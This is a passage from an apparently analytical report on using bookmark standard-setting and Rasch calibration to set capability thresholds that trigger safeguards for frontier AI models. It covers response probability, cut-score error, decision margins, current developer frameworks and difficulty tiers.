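Panels also have trouble with the response probability. Baldwin (2018) writes in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* that panelists' inability to adjust to a different value suggests that they aren't performing the intended task. Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2020) later randomly assigned experts to a value of 0.67 or 0.80 and got substantially different cut scores from the two groups (*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*). Under the Rasch model, a panel that marks the same page at both values sets a cut score 0.68 logits higher at 0.80 than at 0.67, a difference of nearly two pages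 in the example.

For dangerous capabilities the difference could be far larger. If evaluators lowered the response probability from two thirds to one tenth and the panel marked the same page, the cut score would fall by 2.9 logits, more than the booklet's whole range of difficulty. Evaluators therefore have to choose the response probability before the panel meets, and they can't safely convert an old bookmark to a new probability.

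### The standard error of a panel's cut score

Organisers usually report a standard error with a panel's cut score. The simplest way to calculate it is to divide the standard deviation of the panelists' individual cut scores by the square root of the number of panelists. For the seven panelists in the office-task example, the standard deviation is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.11.

The simplest method of estimating the cut score's standard error measures only disagreement among the panelists. If all seven had marked page 3, the standard error would have been zero, even if the calibration had badly misplaced the task on that page. Yet the more the panelists agree on one page, the more their cut score depends on that one task's location. Combining the panel error of 0.11 with the calibration error of 0.37 gives 0.39, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the calibration error, which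 the simplest method leaves out.

Even the panel's share of the error tends to be underestimated. *Modeling Panelist Consistency in Bookmark Standard-Setting Studies* (Fitzpatrick, 2017) modeled that error as variation within and between groups of panelists. Its error estimates tended to be larger than those from the traditional methods, and in simulations its intervals contained the true cut score more often. That makes sense if panelists who discuss their bookmarks influence one another, because twenty such people provide less information than twenty who work alone.

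Another method is to model each panelist's ratings directly. Engelhard (2008), in *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments*, used a version of the Rasch model in which a rating depends on the panelist's severity, the judged difficulty of the item, the round and the cut score. He applied it to 21 panelists who set three cut scores for a third-grade mathematics test in Michigan. The standard errors of the two lower cuts hardly changed over three rounds. For the highest cut, the error variance rose from 0.0225 to 0.0625, so the discussions seem to have made that cut less certain.

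One panel can't establish a pattern, but the highest cut on a school test is the closest equivalent to a trigger for strict safeguards. Engelhard's standard errors come only from the panelists' ratings, so they don't include the error in the calibrated locations. Evaluators would have to add that error themselves, for example by resampling the models many times, recalibrating, and looking up the bookmarked task's new location each time.

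### Missed triggers and false ones

How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions that carry serious risks. One that is too strict holds back useful models and may reduce people's trust in the evaluators, who will need that trust when a real danger appears.

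The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than extra testing. That choice is fairly easy when a false alarm leads only to more tests, but harder when it leads straight to safeguards, which can add computing overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

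A missed trigger is worst when the developer publishes the model's weights. Such releases are often irreversible, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can still add safeguards later.

A simple rule turns these costs into a margin. If a missed trigger costs M and a false one costs F, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model is above the true cut exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm. The developer should then act at a 10% chance. With an error of 0.37 in the cut score, this means lowering the working cut from 1.6 to about 1.1, and with an error of 0.61, to about 0.8. (The calculation treats the model's ability as known and uses no other information about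 the model.)

So a developer can still act cautiously on a poor calibration, but more models then get safeguards they don't need. In the second case, these are all the models between 0.8 and 1.6. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to dispute the margin each time a model falls in that range, and it can cite the imprecise calibration as an argument.

### How developers set triggers now

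Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to levels of capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in these frameworks, but how to determine whether a model has crossed one is still an open question.

Developers use three main kinds of assessment, and none of them requires a full order of difficulty. In a relative assessment, they check whether a new model scores consistently lower than one they have already judged safe. Both models attempt the same tasks, so most errors in the order of tasks cancel out. In a bottleneck assessment, they test one skill that experts believe attackers lack and would need in order to cause serious harm, often comparing the model with human experts. In a threat simulation,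 they have people or models attempt a large part of an attack under controlled conditions and measure how much the model helps.

For full marks under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, a developer has to state which score ranges would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether it fixed those ranges before running the test. Their example is a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, where science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than giving help in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of that skill, so the model needs further testing.

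Ruling a capability out in this way depends on one claim about difficulty, that the test is easier than the real activity. Two questions on the test can swap places in the order of difficulty without changing the conclusion. But a scaffold could still change it, since a model may fail an easy test only because it lacked the right tool.

The same idea applies to a bookmark. In the eight-task example, evaluators could rule the capability out below 0.9, rule it in above 2.3, and do more testing in between. If half the models pass the marked task, the middle range contains three of the eight tasks. If only a tenth pass, it contains five and nearly reaches the tasks on either side, so evaluators could settle few of the uncertain cases with the booklet.

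OpenAI relied on a body of evidence when it assessed its model Astra in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that the company had gathered more evidence, run additional evaluations and now believed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI describes the level in words, saying that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack "many well-protected systems" through them without a human directing each stage.

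That description contains no score or order of tasks, though the phrase "well-protected" separates hard targets from easy ones. Such wording can still apply after a change of scaffold or the leak of a task, either of which would disrupt the order of tasks in a booklet. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI's description is closely connected to the threat, but experts might not agree on whether a model meets it, because they could reasonably differ about how many systems count as "many".

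OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating in November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists results the company published with the release, including 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These results are strong evidence that the model can do dangerous things, since nobody had prepared the flaws as a test. They are less useful for locating a threshold, because a count of flaws found by the newer model can't show how close an earlier version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was rated High, came to Critical.

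A calibrated scale would be most useful for that question. In late November, OpenAI proposed something like one for the whole industry. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. To measure progress, it suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It considers perplexity the closest available approximation to a model's "IQ".

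Perplexity avoids the need to order tasks because it doesn't depend on tasks that a model passes or fails. But it is a single number for general ability, and the evidence on benchmark factors suggests that one number can miss differences between skills, so it would be a poor guide to whether a model had become good at breaking into networks, for example. OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence don't guarantee that people can control a model.

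### Testing whether an order is good enough

The cut score depends on the bookmarked task and its neighbours, so evaluators can concentrate on checking the order of those tasks. The order doesn't need to be right throughout the booklet.

One check is to leave out each family of models in turn, recalibrate, and see whether the tasks near the bookmark keep their ranks. With six families of five models, and half the models passing, leaving one family out will typically move a task's location by about 0.16 logits through chance alone. That is well below a spacing of 0.4, but it understates the uncertainty because any two of these calibrations share most of their models. A method called the jackknife corrects for this overlap by adding up the squares of the six changes, multiplying by five sixths, and taking the square root. Six changes of 0.16 give a standard error of about 0.36, close to the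 best-case figure.

If models in the same family have similar quirks, both the changes and the jackknife error will be larger. The check would therefore give a first estimate of how much family resemblance matters for hazard tasks.

The same check for scaffolds is much harder to pass. If task difficulties vary between scaffolds as much as they do on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, two tasks 0.4 logits apart will be in the opposite order under about 39% of scaffolds. Evaluators with only two or three scaffolds can't measure this variation well, but they can record which tasks near the bookmark change position and tell the panel why.

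A third check divides the models into two halves and calibrates each separately. Each model family should stay in one half, unlike in Paquin and Jain's random split. Evaluators also shouldn't rely on the correlation between the halves. In the eight-task example, with half the models passing, we should expect a correlation of about 0.76, which implies a respectable reliability of 0.86 for all 30 models. But the two halves would still disagree about 41% of the time on which of the tasks at 1.2 and 1.6 is harder.

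The most direct check is to count how many models change sides of the cut score when evaluators recalculate it from each half, and with each family and scaffold left out in turn. Evaluators could then apply safeguards to any model that is above the cut in at least one of these versions. This would make a poor calibration expensive for the developer and give it a reason to pay for a better one.

*SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), includes a school-testing study in which researchers repeatedly drew samples of 10 to 200 test-takers from a large data set and compared the results with those from the full data. Nobody has the full data for a hazard suite, but several public benchmarks have results from hundreds of open models. Evaluators could draw samples of 30 models from these to find out how often a small calibration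 puts neighbouring tasks in the wrong order.

Some evidence should come from outside the calibration. *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* lists comparison with other standard-setting methods as one external criterion for judging a panel's work. Evaluators could have a second panel directly estimate, as SaferAI did, how much models at different levels would help an attacker, then check whether it places the danger point at about the same level as the first panel did.

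In the eight-task booklet, the standard error has to be about 0.2 logits for the 95% interval to extend no more than one page either side of the bookmark. That takes 100 unrelated models if half of them pass the marked task, and nearly 280 if a tenth do. With 30 models, the tasks would have to be further apart, so the same 2.8 logits would have room for only four tasks if half the models pass and three if a tenth do.

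### Difficulty tiers

If results from 30 models can distinguish only three or four levels of difficulty, evaluators might as well sort the tasks into that many tiers. Gekker and colleagues accept a scale as simple as easy, medium and hard, though they prefer a more concrete one. At a minimum, they want the scale to make it easy to see how a task's difficulty relates to the capability threshold.

Suppose a suite has three tiers of three tasks each, centred on 0.2, 1.4 and 2.6 logits. If half the models pass, a typical task from one tier would appear harder than a typical task from the next tier up about 1% of the time. If a tenth pass, this would happen about 8% of the time. The average location of three tasks also has a smaller standard error than the estimated location of one task, about 0.21 compared with 0.37, provided the errors are independent.

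The order of tiers also changes less than the order of individual tasks when the scaffold changes. If scaffolds vary as much as they do on the leaderboard, any given scaffold would reverse about 20% of pairs of tasks from neighbouring tiers, but would reverse the averages of the two tiers only about 8% of the time. Cyber tasks have already been grouped this way by first solve time, though Gekker and colleagues warn that some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try a huge number of possibilities.

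A trigger could then be a simple count. Suppose a model gets safeguards if it solves at least two of the three middle tasks, with ten attempts at each. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve any one task 65% of the time and trigger the safeguards 72% of the time. One with a 1% chance per attempt would trigger them about 3% of the time. This rule includes the low response probability that suits an attacker, and it doesn't require placing any task on a difficulty scale. Gekker and colleagues use a similar number in their example, which sets the threshold at a 10% success rate for an attack inside a network. They also recommend enough overlap between tasks that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't decide the outcome, and three similar tasks per tier are a start.

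The tiers might have to differ for different attackers. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno describes a harm as becoming feasible for an attacker once they have enough resources and expertise, which AI can add to. The same model may give one attacker enough and leave another far short. An employee who already knows a company's network gains little from a model that can map it, however hard that task is. A panel would therefore need to specify the attacker before deciding which tier should trigger safeguards.

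Tiers lose a lot of information. A model can gain 1.2 logits, enough to raise its success rate on a task from 50% to 77%, and still be in the same tier. Three tiers have only two boundaries, so they can't support a finely graded set of safeguards. Tiers also need gaps between them, but a suite built from realistic attacks will include tasks that fall in those gaps. Evaluators would have to drop these tasks, which might be the ones that show a model approaching a boundary, or accept that some of them will be in the wrong tier.

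Without a common scale, evaluators also can't link new tasks to old ones statistically. Someone has to judge which tier each new task belongs in, and the meaning of "medium" could drift upwards as experts get used to stronger models. Evaluators could detect this drift by keeping a few tasks from each tier secret and rerunning them alongside the new tasks on old open models.
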